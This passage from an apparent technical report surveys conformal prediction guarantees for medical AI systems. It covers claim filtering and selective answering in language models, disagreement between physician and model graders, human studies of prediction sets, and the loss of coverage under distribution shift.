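*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* offers the reverse guarantee, that a summary keeps a document's important content at a chosen rate. A developer could combine the two ideas by having physicians mark essential warnings in the calibration answers, then withholding any answer from which the filter would delete one. This would protect only warnings that the model had written.

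### How much text survives

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) reports the main medical experiment on claim filtering. The experiment used MedLFQA, a collection of medical questions that call for long answers. At a 90% target, the improved filter kept 39% of the claims, compared with 24% before the improvement.

Part of the improvement came from a better confidence score, which combined four existing ones, including repetition and the model's own assessment of each claim. Cherian and colleagues also let the guarantee vary with the question, so that more text could be kept on hard topics. An extension of the method for overlapping patient groups keeps these varying guarantees accurate by grouping answers with similar stated probabilities, so that about 70% of the answers labelled 70% should be free of false claims.

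The system's probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%, so a reader might get a fairly full answer about shingles with a note that it has a 60% chance of containing no errors. That is less misleading than attaching 90% to every answer, but a regulator seems very unlikely to accept it for advice that patients follow on their own.

Filtering still removes most claims from the answers of newer models. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (October 2026) tested it on general-knowledge questions with systems that search for sources, including one built on GPT-6 Luna. At a 95% target, only 17% to 60% of the questions had any answer text left, and 11% to 43% of the claims remained.

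The proof counts a blank answer as a success, since it contains nothing false. With 83% of answers blank, a 95% guarantee would hold even if 29% of the non-blank answers contained an unsupported claim. The actual results were much better, with between 89% and 96% of non-blank answers fully supported, depending on the system and the questions. The lower figure is still well short of the 95% a reader would expect.

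*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the share of answers that are not blank and the share that still contain enough correct information to answer the question. Any application to a regulator should include both measures, but they would not detect the ibuprofen problem, because the filtered answer still gives the dose the person asked about.

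Chen and colleagues also deliberately violated the exchangeability assumption. They set the cut-off on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model. The share of answers free of false claims could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers blank.

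Deleting claims is a crude method, and there are several alternatives. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines several models' judgements to keep more claims at the same target. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) cites evidence that making a claim less specific can work better than deleting it. In the ibuprofen example, this approach might have kept the warning that "some people should ask a doctor before taking this".

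Claims can also depend on one another. "Halve this dose in kidney disease" is meaningless if the claim stating the dose has been removed. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* notes that the original method treats each claim separately, which suits short biographies but not reasoning. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) keep a chain of reasoning only up to the first doubtful step, so each remaining step still has the earlier steps it relies on. They tested this mostly on mathematics. It would be a poor choice for advice to patients, because the warnings often come last and could be cut.

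Another option is to limit the average share of false claims in an answer instead of requiring that there be none, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does for medical questions. But deleting claims can raise this share. If one of five claims is false and the filter deletes two true ones, the share rises from 20% to 33%. Ordinary risk control requires the loss, here the share of false claims, to move in one direction as the cut-off changes, so this limit needs a more general method.

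### Answering only when confident

Selective answering gives one complete answer or none. The developer asks the model the calibration questions, has a grader mark each answer, and gives each answer an uncertainty score. The software then answers a new question only if the answer's score is below a cut-off. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) choose the loosest cut-off for which an upper confidence bound on the error rate stays within a limit.

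Suppose the limit on the error rate is 5%. With one cut-off, the system answers 400 of the calibration questions and gets 12 wrong, or 3%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 4.8%, so this cut-off passes. A looser cut-off gives 500 answers with 20 wrong, or 4%, but the bound is about 5.8%, so it fails. If the developer is choosing among ten cut-offs, each bound must be calculated at 99.5% confidence to keep the overall confidence at 95%. The bound for the first cut-off then rises to about 6%, so that cut-off fails too.

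This guarantee applies to the answers a doctor sees, so it is closer than marginal coverage to what the doctor wants to know. It also leaves each answer whole, including its warnings.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models on general questions, splitting the data at random 100 times. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with free-text answers, the models could answer between 24% and 72% of the questions under a 5% limit when calibration succeeded. Calibration often failed, finding no acceptable cut-off in 34 of the 100 splits for the smallest Qwen model and in 99 for Vicuna-7B.

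The theorem counts a failed calibration as safe because the system then answers nothing. But a company would sell only the systems that passed, and those may have passed by luck. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice collection, Vicuna-13B passed in 14 of the 100 calibrations, and its average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%, above the limit. The printed algorithm is also less strict than the proof, because it tries every cut-off at the full error allowance, while the proof divides the allowance among cut-offs fixed beforehand. A regulator should ask for the stricter version and a count of failed calibrations.

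Medical questions may be harder to sort this way. In Mariya's multiple-choice experiments, which set no formal bound, Qwen's error rate on the English questions fell from 43.9% to 9.8% when it answered only the 20% on which it was most confident. In Arabic the rate fell from 57.0% to 35.4%, and the Jais model did even worse. These models are weak by current standards, but the results show how little it helps to abstain when a model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors.

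*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports better selection of answers on TriviaQA but does not treat this as evidence of reliable abstention on other datasets. Abstaining can also cause harm, since a patient with chest pain who gets no answer may delay seeking care. Wu and colleagues included a "do nothing" option in their medical benchmark to measure the harm of inaction.

### Who decides what is correct

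All of these guarantees are relative to the reference standard. Cheung and colleagues state that their method controls risk "relative to these annotations". If the annotations are wrong, the proof still holds, but the risk it bounds is measured against the wrong standard.

Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo grade the claims by comparing them with a reference answer. In one part of their data, physicians wrote the reference answers to 201 questions and language models wrote the rest. In claim filtering, a claim generally counts as true only if the reference answer supports it. If a physician's reference answer about ibuprofen didn't mention blood thinners, the grader could mark a warning about them as false. The developer would then raise the cut-off to remove similar warnings.

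Physicians also disagree with one another. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians judge answers from five language models to 200 questions based on German medical flashcards. On average, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict 84.1% of the time and had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.51 between two physicians in Japan who checked answers against detailed criteria.

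If two physicians disagree about 16% of a system's answers, at least one of them must reject at least 8%, so they can't both find that 95% are correct. The system's coverage would then depend on which physician the company had hired. Disagreement should be less common when the answers are better than those in the German study, where the models were right only 18% to 66% of the time.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines why physicians disagreed when grading health conversations. They disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few unusual graders would hardly reduce disagreement. Missing context in the question more than doubled the odds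 of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better descriptions of the patient might therefore improve a reference standard, although most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

### Language models as graders

The FDA may accept independent, qualified language models as graders, and the best ones now agree with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with each other. In the German study, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' majority verdict, compared with 0.71 for a typical physician and the majority of the other nine.

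A model that grades one task well can grade another poorly. Buckley and colleagues had three leading models score the same answers to a set of diagnostic cases using the same criteria. Gemini gave an average score of 74%, the same as physicians, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. On other cases, Claude was more generous than the physicians. After training on between two and 46 physician-scored cases per task, a smaller model agreed with physicians nearly as closely as they agreed with each other on most tasks, so a company could tune a grader to its own panel with fairly few scored cases.

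The evidence on whether models favour their own answers when grading is mixed. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points compared with graders from other model families. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference in three stronger models. Until someone settles this, a grader should come from a different developer than the system under test.

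Graders should also be able to decline to judge an answer. On the hardest German questions, the median physician declined to judge 13.7% of the answers. Seven of the nine model graders declined at most about 0.5% of the time overall, and two of the strongest never did.

### What a 5% grading error does to a 95% claim

Suppose a company filters claims with a 95% target and grades 1,000 answers, 400 of which contain a false claim before filtering. The grader never rejects a good answer but wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones, or 20 answers. The company therefore sees 380 bad answers, sets the cut-off so that 50 of them still contain a false claim after filtering, and reports that 95% of its filtered answers are free of false claims.

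If the 20 missed answers are like the other bad ones, the filter will fix most of them too. About 2.6 will keep their false claim, which brings the total to 52.6 bad answers and the true figure to 94.7%, a small error.

But the grader may have missed those 20 because it makes the same mistake as the model, such as accepting an outdated drug recommendation. The model would then assign high confidence to the false claims, and all 20 could pass the filter. That would make 70 bad answers in total and lower the true figure to 93%. The miss rate would be 7%, which is 40% higher than the 5% the company claims.

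A more biased grader causes a larger error. If half of a model's answers are wrong and it overrates its own answers by eight points, it could be passing 16% of the wrong ones. In the same example, that is 64 wrong answers, and the true figure could be as low as 88.6%. An audit that uses the same grader would repeat the error, however large.

When the grader wrongly rejects good answers, the system becomes less useful. If it rejects 5% of them, the company will see a 5% error rate even when nothing is wrong, so it can reach its target only by deleting more. Random errors mostly have this effect. *IntroConformal* (2026), a study of claims about images, reversed 15% of the calibration labels at random, and the true error rate fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%. In *SCOPE* (2026), a study of models that compare pairs of answers, many systems gave almost no verdicts when 20% of the labels were wrong.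 Random label errors are therefore fairly harmless to the guarantee, but *IntroConformal* warns that a consistent bias may not be.

A company can correct for a biased grader if it measures the bias. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small sample labelled by people to estimate how often the grader wrongly passes and wrongly fails answers, then adjusts the statistical test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly combines a small human-labelled set with a large machine-graded one.

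The small sample has to contain enough bad answers. To show with 95% confidence that a grader passes no more than 5% of them, physicians need 59 confirmed bad answers, all of which the grader rejected. If only 5% of filtered answers are bad, physicians would have to read about 1,180 to find 59. They would find bad answers faster by reading unfiltered ones, but this would provide less evidence about the confident errors that survive the filter.

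### Wording for a label

A label should name the judge and describe what the reader will see. With a physician panel as the reference standard, the three designs could support these statements:

| Design | Wording | Figures to print with it |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers | "For at least 85% of questions like those tested, the list includes an answer that a physician panel accepted." | Average length of the list |
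| Claim filtering | "At least 90% of responses, counting blank ones, contain no statement that a physician panel judged false. Important warnings may be missing." | Share of blank responses, share of claims kept, rate of serious omissions |
| Selective answering | "We are 95% confident that a physician panel would judge no more than 5% of the answers given to be wrong." | Share of questions answered |

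The first label should separately count any lists that include "everything else", because a panel cannot accept that entry as an answer. The theorems behind the first two designs give guarantees that hold on average over calibration sets, so a company would need an audit of the finished system before printing either statement. The claim-filtering label also needs its own study in which physicians look for omissions as well as false claims.

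## Studies of people using prediction sets

A prediction set counts as correct if the right answer is anywhere in it, but a doctor still has to settle on one diagnosis or treatment. The share of right decisions is

$$P(\text{right decision}) = c\,a+(1-c)\,b,$$

where $c$ is coverage, $a$ is how often people decide correctly when the set contains the answer, and $b$ is how often they do when it doesn't. Conformal prediction controls only $c$. With 95% coverage and $b$ at 40%, doctors would be right 87.5% of the time if $a$ were 90%, but only 68.5% of the time if $a$ were 70%, and some might do better than that alone.

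Estimates of $a$ and $b$ have to come from studies of people. Researchers have run several large ones since 2023, nearly all with online volunteers labelling pictures or short texts. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial in which clinicians or patients used conformal prediction sets.

### Sets against a fixed list

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave each of 450 paid participants one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers and 50 saw a conformal set. Both kinds of list had about the same coverage, between 92% and 98% depending on the task. The conformal sets were smaller, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers,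 and contained more answers when the model's predictions were less certain.

People given conformal sets scored 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations higher on every task than people given three answers. They scored 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations higher than people working alone. On the Reddit comments, average accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers.

This is good evidence that a set of varying size helps more than a fixed list with the same coverage. But the model's own top answer was right for 67.2% of the comments, so participants would have done better to copy it every time. The same was true of the Wikipedia task. If a company compared doctors who used its sets only with unaided doctors, it could miss that the model's top answer alone was more accurate than either group.

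Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. In a follow-up with 50 new participants, Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient score on the Reddit comments, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 answers at the same target coverage. Participants' accuracy fell to 56.9%, apparently because fewer sets contained just one answer. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that two systems with equal coverage can differ in how much they help.

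### Large sets and unfamiliar images

Medical sets are often much larger than these, relative to the number of options. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested large sets in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Jessica Hullman, who wrote the critique of common misconceptions described earlier, was a coauthor. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw either no prediction, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set with a 95% target. The top answer and top ten answers came with the model's probabilities, but the conformal sets did not.

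Four of the 16 images were ordinary photographs like those in the model's training data. The researchers had distorted the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost, which made them unlike the training data. Participants' overall accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with one predicted answer, 64% with ten and 66% with a prediction set. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any prediction.

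The differences were larger within particular groups of images. On hard ordinary photographs, people were right 74% of the time when the sets averaged eight labels and 53% when they averaged about 51, although coverage was 90% for both. On easy spoiled images, where every display contained the right label, people were right about 90% of the time when shown a single answer and about 80% when shown a set.

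The results for hard spoiled images are the most useful for judging coverage:

| Images | Average set size | Coverage of the sets | No prediction | One answer | Ten answers | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets | 30 | 90% | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Larger sets | 91 | 90% | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

In the second row, the sets contained the right label for nine of the ten images, but people did no better with the sets than without any help. When a set contained the right label, people chose it at most 57% of the time, and that maximum assumes nobody was right when the set missed. Each row covers only ten images, which the researchers selected by difficulty and set size, so the exact figures would change with other images. Coverage was not guaranteed on the spoiled images because they were not exchangeable with the calibration images.

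Participants seem to have searched the large sets and picked the wrong label, rather than ignoring them. Nearly half of those with sets took all their answers for spoiled images from the set. When they answered wrongly on ordinary photographs, the right label had been on the screen 60% of the time. A set of 91 labels is an extreme case, but a doctor reading a set containing four of five possible diagnoses has the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

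Participants were also poor judges of how much the displays had helped them. Zhang and colleagues asked what they would pay to use the same display again, and the average was between $1.70 and $1.84 for all three displays, about twice the extra bonus that people had earned with them. A survey showing that doctors were satisfied would therefore be weak evidence of benefit.

### Confining people to the set

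Letting people choose only from a prediction set stops them from overruling a good one. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment that collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted noisy images into 16 categories. Participants had to pick an answer from the set in the strict version, but could choose "Other" and give a different answer in the lenient version. They did better on average with the strict version, which suggests that they often rejected the set's answers when they should have chosen one of them.

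The model in that experiment was right about 85% of the time, while people working alone on the same kind of image were right 77% of the time. Limiting people to the model's shortlist should help when the model is more accurate than they are. The result may not transfer to medicine, because a doctor may know things about a patient that nobody entered into the software. Software also can't prevent a doctor from choosing a diagnosis outside the set, but an order form that lists only the tests for diagnoses in the set would come close.

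The strict version can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a doctor working alone would diagnose 800 of 1,000 patients correctly. A strict system with 95% coverage omits the right diagnosis for 50 patients, and the doctor alone would have diagnosed 30 of them correctly. If the system also corrects 80 of the doctor's mistakes, accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but 30 patients get a wrong diagnosis because of the software.

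*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to limit this harm with risk control. The developer collects answers from people working alone and counts the correct ones that the prediction set would have excluded. With 999 calibration cases and a limit of 1%, the set can exclude at most nine correct answers. The developer can do this before anyone uses the system, which is an advantage in medicine.

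The method assumes that removing wrong options from a set that contains the right answer never causes a person to answer incorrectly. No experiment can test this, because the same person can't answer the same question afresh with two different sets. A weaker assumption about averages is testable, but it gives only a range for the harm, and Straitouri and colleagues found that the range was often wide. In their image experiments, every cut-off strict enough to exclude any options caused some harm on average, and the cut-offs with the highest accuracy caused harm above the 1% limit.

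### Wrong single answers and the meaning of 95%

Single-answer sets are probably the most dangerous kind when they are wrong, although they also help the most when they are right. None of these experiments separately reports how people responded to wrong single-answer sets, but the first row of the table above suggests the likely effect. The model's top answer was wrong for all ten of those images, and people who saw it were right 17% of the time, compared with 24% for people who saw no prediction. A single-answer set gives a doctor even less reason for doubt than a top answer alone, because it comes with a coverage figure. That figure can be too high for these sets, as it was in Mariya's exam experiments.

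The wording on the screen can also mislead people. In the Reddit task, Cresswell and colleagues told participants "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the listed emotions. The 92% is an average over all comments, but this wording presents it as the probability for the comment on the screen, much as Bellotti and Zhao do for a patient. The figure was the same whether the set contained one emotion or five. A doctor who reads "95%" beside a short list for an unusual patient could also mistake the average for that patient's probability, with worse consequences.

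Participants nevertheless chose from the conformal sets about as often as the stated coverage would suggest (92% of the time for the Reddit comments). But the software showed them the correct answer after each of 20 practice questions and 50 test questions, so they could learn how far to trust the sets. An emergency physician, by contrast, may not learn the true diagnosis for weeks, if ever. The experiments did not compare wordings, so it isn't known whether "95 of 100 lists like this one" would work better.

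Even a doctor who understands the guarantee has no obvious rule for using it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is "underdefined". If the set contains pulmonary embolism and collapsed lung, whether to order a scan depends on how likely each one is. The doctor could learn this directly from reliable probabilities for each diagnosis, but not from the set.

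### Equal coverage and unequal benefit

Calibrating separately for each patient group can give every group the same coverage. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues tested whether it also helps people equally with each group. They recruited 600 participants for three tasks: guessing a person's occupation from a photograph, guessing it from a short biography, and recognising emotion in a voice recording. The people in the photographs were grouped by age, and those in the biographies and recordings by sex.

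For the photographs, separate calibration cut the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6. It did so by giving the harder groups larger sets, so the largest gap in average set size grew from 0.75 answers to 3.16.

With ordinary sets, the odds of a right answer were 1.34 times as high as without help for photographs of younger people, and 1.08 times as high for older people. With equal coverage, the figures were 1.37 and 0.91. If participants working alone had been right 60% of the time for both groups, equal coverage would have raised accuracy to about 67% for younger people and lowered it to about 58% for older people. The fall for older people was not statistically significant, but equal coverage widened the gap in benefit between groups in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues measured this gap by dividing the odds ratio of the group that gained most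 by that of the group that gained least. It rose from 1.26 to 1.51 for photographs, from 1.12 to 1.33 for biographies and from 1.01 to 1.28 for voices.

They recommend making the average set size equal across groups instead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Beyond Procedure* using a wider range of data, but with language models in place of human participants. The simulated users ranked the methods in the same order as real users had, which is encouraging but doesn't make them a substitute for doctors.

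A regulator shouldn't adopt equal set size as its rule for medicine. Two groups could both get lists of two diagnoses, with 98% coverage for one and 85% for the other, and the lists would miss the correct diagnosis more than seven times as often in the second group. It would be safer to keep a minimum coverage for each group and measure how much the sets improve decisions about each group. If a system can't do well on both measures, it probably needs a better model for the group it serves worse.

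### Clinicians

The closest evidence from clinicians comes from tools that list possible answers without a stated coverage guarantee, or from systems that abstain. Straitouri and colleagues cite a 2021 study of a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions. Physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied model abstention with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI predictions. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, and the others saw the message "the model defers to you"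 in place of each wrong prediction.

On the conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left significantly more conditions untreated than they had without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this.

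This matters for any design that answers when the prediction set is small and defers when it is large. Developers usually estimate the benefit of deferral by assuming that clinicians then decide as they would have without the software, but in this experiment they did not. The experiment also favored the software, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to decide without knowing the diagnoses, and would show some wrong predictions.

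It also matters when clinicians see a model's output. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five physicians made a diagnosis before seeing a language model's suggestions and six worked with the model from the start. Accuracy improved by similar amounts, but the first group ended up agreeing more closely with the model. Eleven physicians are too few to settle which order is safer, but a manufacturer should test the order its instructions prescribe.

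### The public

The best evidence about patients comes from a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, though it did not use prediction sets. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and 1,298 people in Britain had to work out what might be wrong and what to do next. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

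According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), the models on their own identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The 94.9% resembles a coverage figure, and it fell by about 60 points once people were involved. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the drop to both the users' messages and the chatbots' answers. Users often didn't know what information to provide, and small differences in wording led to very different answers. One person with symptoms of a brain haemorrhage described the "worst headache ever" and was told to go to hospital, while another wrote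 "terrible" and was told to lie down in a dark room. The answers also mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart.

A conformal set could help only with the last of these problems. The others come from the questions people type. If a developer calibrates on complete scenarios written by doctors, the calibration data are not exchangeable with patients' questions. The three models are now old, and a current one might ask for the missing details. But lack of medical knowledge was not the main obstacle even for the older models, so a higher exam score alone would not remove that obstacle.

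Two studies of skin conditions also show that an accurate suggestion guarantees little. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) reports a randomised comparison in which people correctly identified 22.8% of conditions with an AI tool and 7.9% with a web search, but their understanding of what to do next did not improve. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (Columbia DBMI) describes a study of nearly 800 participants in which fluent explanations made laypeople more likely to trust an AI diagnosis whether or not it was right. Clinical training greatly reduced this effect.

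### What coverage implies, and the trial that would supply the rest

Coverage alone limits how much prediction sets can help only when users must choose from the set. Their accuracy then can't exceed the set's coverage, and the set can't exclude a right answer more often than the miss rate. If users can choose any answer, coverage doesn't limit their accuracy. Coverage doesn't guarantee a minimum benefit in either case, so a regulator can't infer from 95% coverage that doctors will do better with the system than without it.

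Makers of diagnostic imaging software have a standard way to measure this, the reader study, in which clinicians judge the same cases with and without the software. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes one from 2022. Ten expert and 11 less experienced endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 video clips of real colonoscopies, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Laboratory analysis of the tissue provided the correct diagnoses.

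This design suits prediction sets well because each doctor serves as their own comparison, the cases are real and the reference standard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the software. But everybody worked unaided first, so practice could explain part of any improvement. A study of prediction sets should randomise the order and withhold the correct answers until the end.

For the chest pain system, emergency physicians could judge past patients' records with no AI, with the model's top answer, or with the prediction set. The main outcome should be the decision, such as whether to order a scan, with missed embolisms and unnecessary scans counted separately. The study would need about 900 independent decisions under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 85%. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same physician tend to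 be similar.

At 95% coverage, those 900 decisions would include only about 45 in which the set left out the right diagnosis, enough to estimate $b$ to within about 15 percentage points. The company could add more of these cases and correct for the excess with the formula at the start of this section. But physicians who keep seeing wrong sets will learn to distrust them, so a separate group should probably read the extra cases.

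A reader study still takes place away from the ward, with no queue of patients and no consequences. For a high-risk use, the regulator would also want a randomised trial in working emergency departments, the most demanding of the FDA's forms of clinical confirmation. The trial would have to randomise whole hospitals or shifts, since physicians can't easily forget what the software has taught them. If patients will use the tool directly, the company should measure coverage on messages in which patients describe their own symptoms in their own words.

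## Coverage after release: new patients, changed models and monitoring

A trial measures coverage for one version of a system and one set of patients. After release, other hospitals adopt the system, and the company or its suppliers update the software. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on measuring the performance of AI devices in use, the FDA also lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data and guidelines. Any of these can cause a distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to set the cut-off and those the system now handles. The coverage theorem then no longer applies, and only new data can show how far coverage has fallen.

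### A new scanner and unusual tissue

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) trained a system to detect prostate cancer in images of 6,951 biopsies (small tissue samples). They calibrated it on another 837 biopsies and tested it on 794 from the same laboratory and scanners, with a target coverage of 99.9%. The prediction sets missed the correct answer once. For 22% of the biopsies, they contained both "benign" and "cancer", so a pathologist would have to decide.

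Olsson and colleagues' calibration set was too small to guarantee 99.9% coverage. They calibrated benign and cancerous biopsies separately, with 471 and 366 cases, but the usual formula requires at least 999 of each.

The study also included 449 slides that two scanners had photographed. A system trained on images from one scanner kept its coverage on new images from that scanner. On the other scanner's images of the same slides, its miss rate exceeded the allowed rate at every level. The tissue was identical, so only the scanner can explain the difference. Coverage also failed on biopsies from a second Swedish laboratory and from a Norwegian hospital.

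Olsson and colleagues then estimated how many new cases a hospital would need to detect such a shift by comparing the system's predictions on those cases with its predictions on the calibration set. They estimated 49 for the new scanner, and 10 and 12 for the two outside laboratories. These numbers are encouragingly small, but the comparison doesn't measure how much coverage was lost. The researchers also knew in advance that something had changed. A hospital that ran the same test every week would sometimes get a false alarm.

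A final test used 179 biopsies of rare tissue types, which are often hard for pathologists too. Without prediction sets, the system misclassified 44 of them. With prediction sets, the sets left out the correct label for three biopsies and included both labels for 143. This is much safer, but three misses in 179 is about 17 times the allowed rate. Two of the three misses were among the six samples of Cowper's glands, which are harmless but can look like cancer.

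### Language models on unfamiliar subjects

Language models similarly lose coverage when the subject of the questions changes. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrated 16 open models on one subject from the MMLU exam collection and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The target coverage was 90%. Every model had pairs with coverage well below the target, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short.

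In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the problem with a better nonconformity score. Most scores use only the model's output, but theirs also uses its internal layers. At each layer, it measures how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about an answer. On a harder version of MMLU, with calibration and test questions from different subjects, the average miss rate was 11.9% with this score and 14.4% with an earlier method. The sets were smaller too, averaging 1.8 answers instead of 2.2. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their score restores the guarantee after a shift. The score also requires access to the model's internal states, which suppliers of closed models don't normally give.

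All the questions came from exams, as in Kumar and colleagues' test across subjects, so these results may understate the loss on patients' own messages. But the models were fairly weak by current standards, and a stronger model might lose less.

### Correcting the cut-off for new patients

Suppose 200 of 1,000 calibration cases are patients over 75, and coverage is 87% for them and 97% for everyone else, or 95% overall. At a new hospital where 60% of patients are over 75, the same cut-off gives 91% coverage. If a company knows how its patients have changed, it can reweight the calibration set to match.

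Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight $w$, which is how common that type of patient is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one. Here an older patient counts three times (60% divided by 20%) and a younger one counts half. For a new patient with record $X$, the cut-off is the smallest value $q$ for which

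$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le q} w(X_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)+w(X)}\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of calibration case $i$. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary rule.

They tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage before they changed the mix of cases and 82.2% afterwards. Reweighting raised it to 90.8%, but they used the exact weights, which a hospital would have to estimate. Reweighting also made coverage vary more between trials, because unequal weights reduce the effective number of calibration cases. This number is commonly estimated as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which gives 500 for the 1,000 cases in the example above.

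Cruder formulas can make the loss look far worse. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a shift in which one rare type of case becomes about 21 times as common and almost nothing else changes. Under this shift, some bounds on coverage after a single calibration treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller.

Reweighting and the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès for overlapping groups both fail if the same record starts to point to different diagnoses than before, as it might in an epidemic. Reweighting also can't help with types of patient absent from the calibration set.

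Typed questions raise a further difficulty because hardly any two are the same, so nobody can count how common each one is. Lin and colleagues convert each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then train a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. Calibration questions that resemble the new ones get more weight. The company needs a batch of new questions but not their answers. An unfamiliar question could have so much weight that its prediction set would have to include every option, so the method replaces that weight with the largest weight among the calibration questions.

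This improved coverage most where ordinary conformal prediction did worst, but it made the prediction sets larger. The guaranteed coverage is also now the target minus a gap, which depends on how much the distribution of scores differs in the new setting. Nobody can measure that gap without knowing the correct answers.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumptions about the patients at all. Their software adjusts the cut-off after every case, using a working miss rate $\alpha_t$:

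$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target miss rate of 5% and a step of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate from 5% to 4.525%, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it to 5.025%.

Whatever happens to the data, the average miss rate over $T$ cases is then within $191/T$ of the 5% target. This guarantee is weak at first, because the miss rate could still be 13% after 2,400 cases, and the company would need 19,100 cases to guarantee a figure within one percentage point of the target. Very large sets in later months can also offset earlier misses in the average without helping the patients already missed. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods.

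Gibbs and Candès tested their method on share prices, where the correct answer arrives the next day, but a hospital may wait weeks for a diagnosis. The regulator would also have to approve a rule for changing the cut-off, rather than a single fixed cut-off.

### When the model changes

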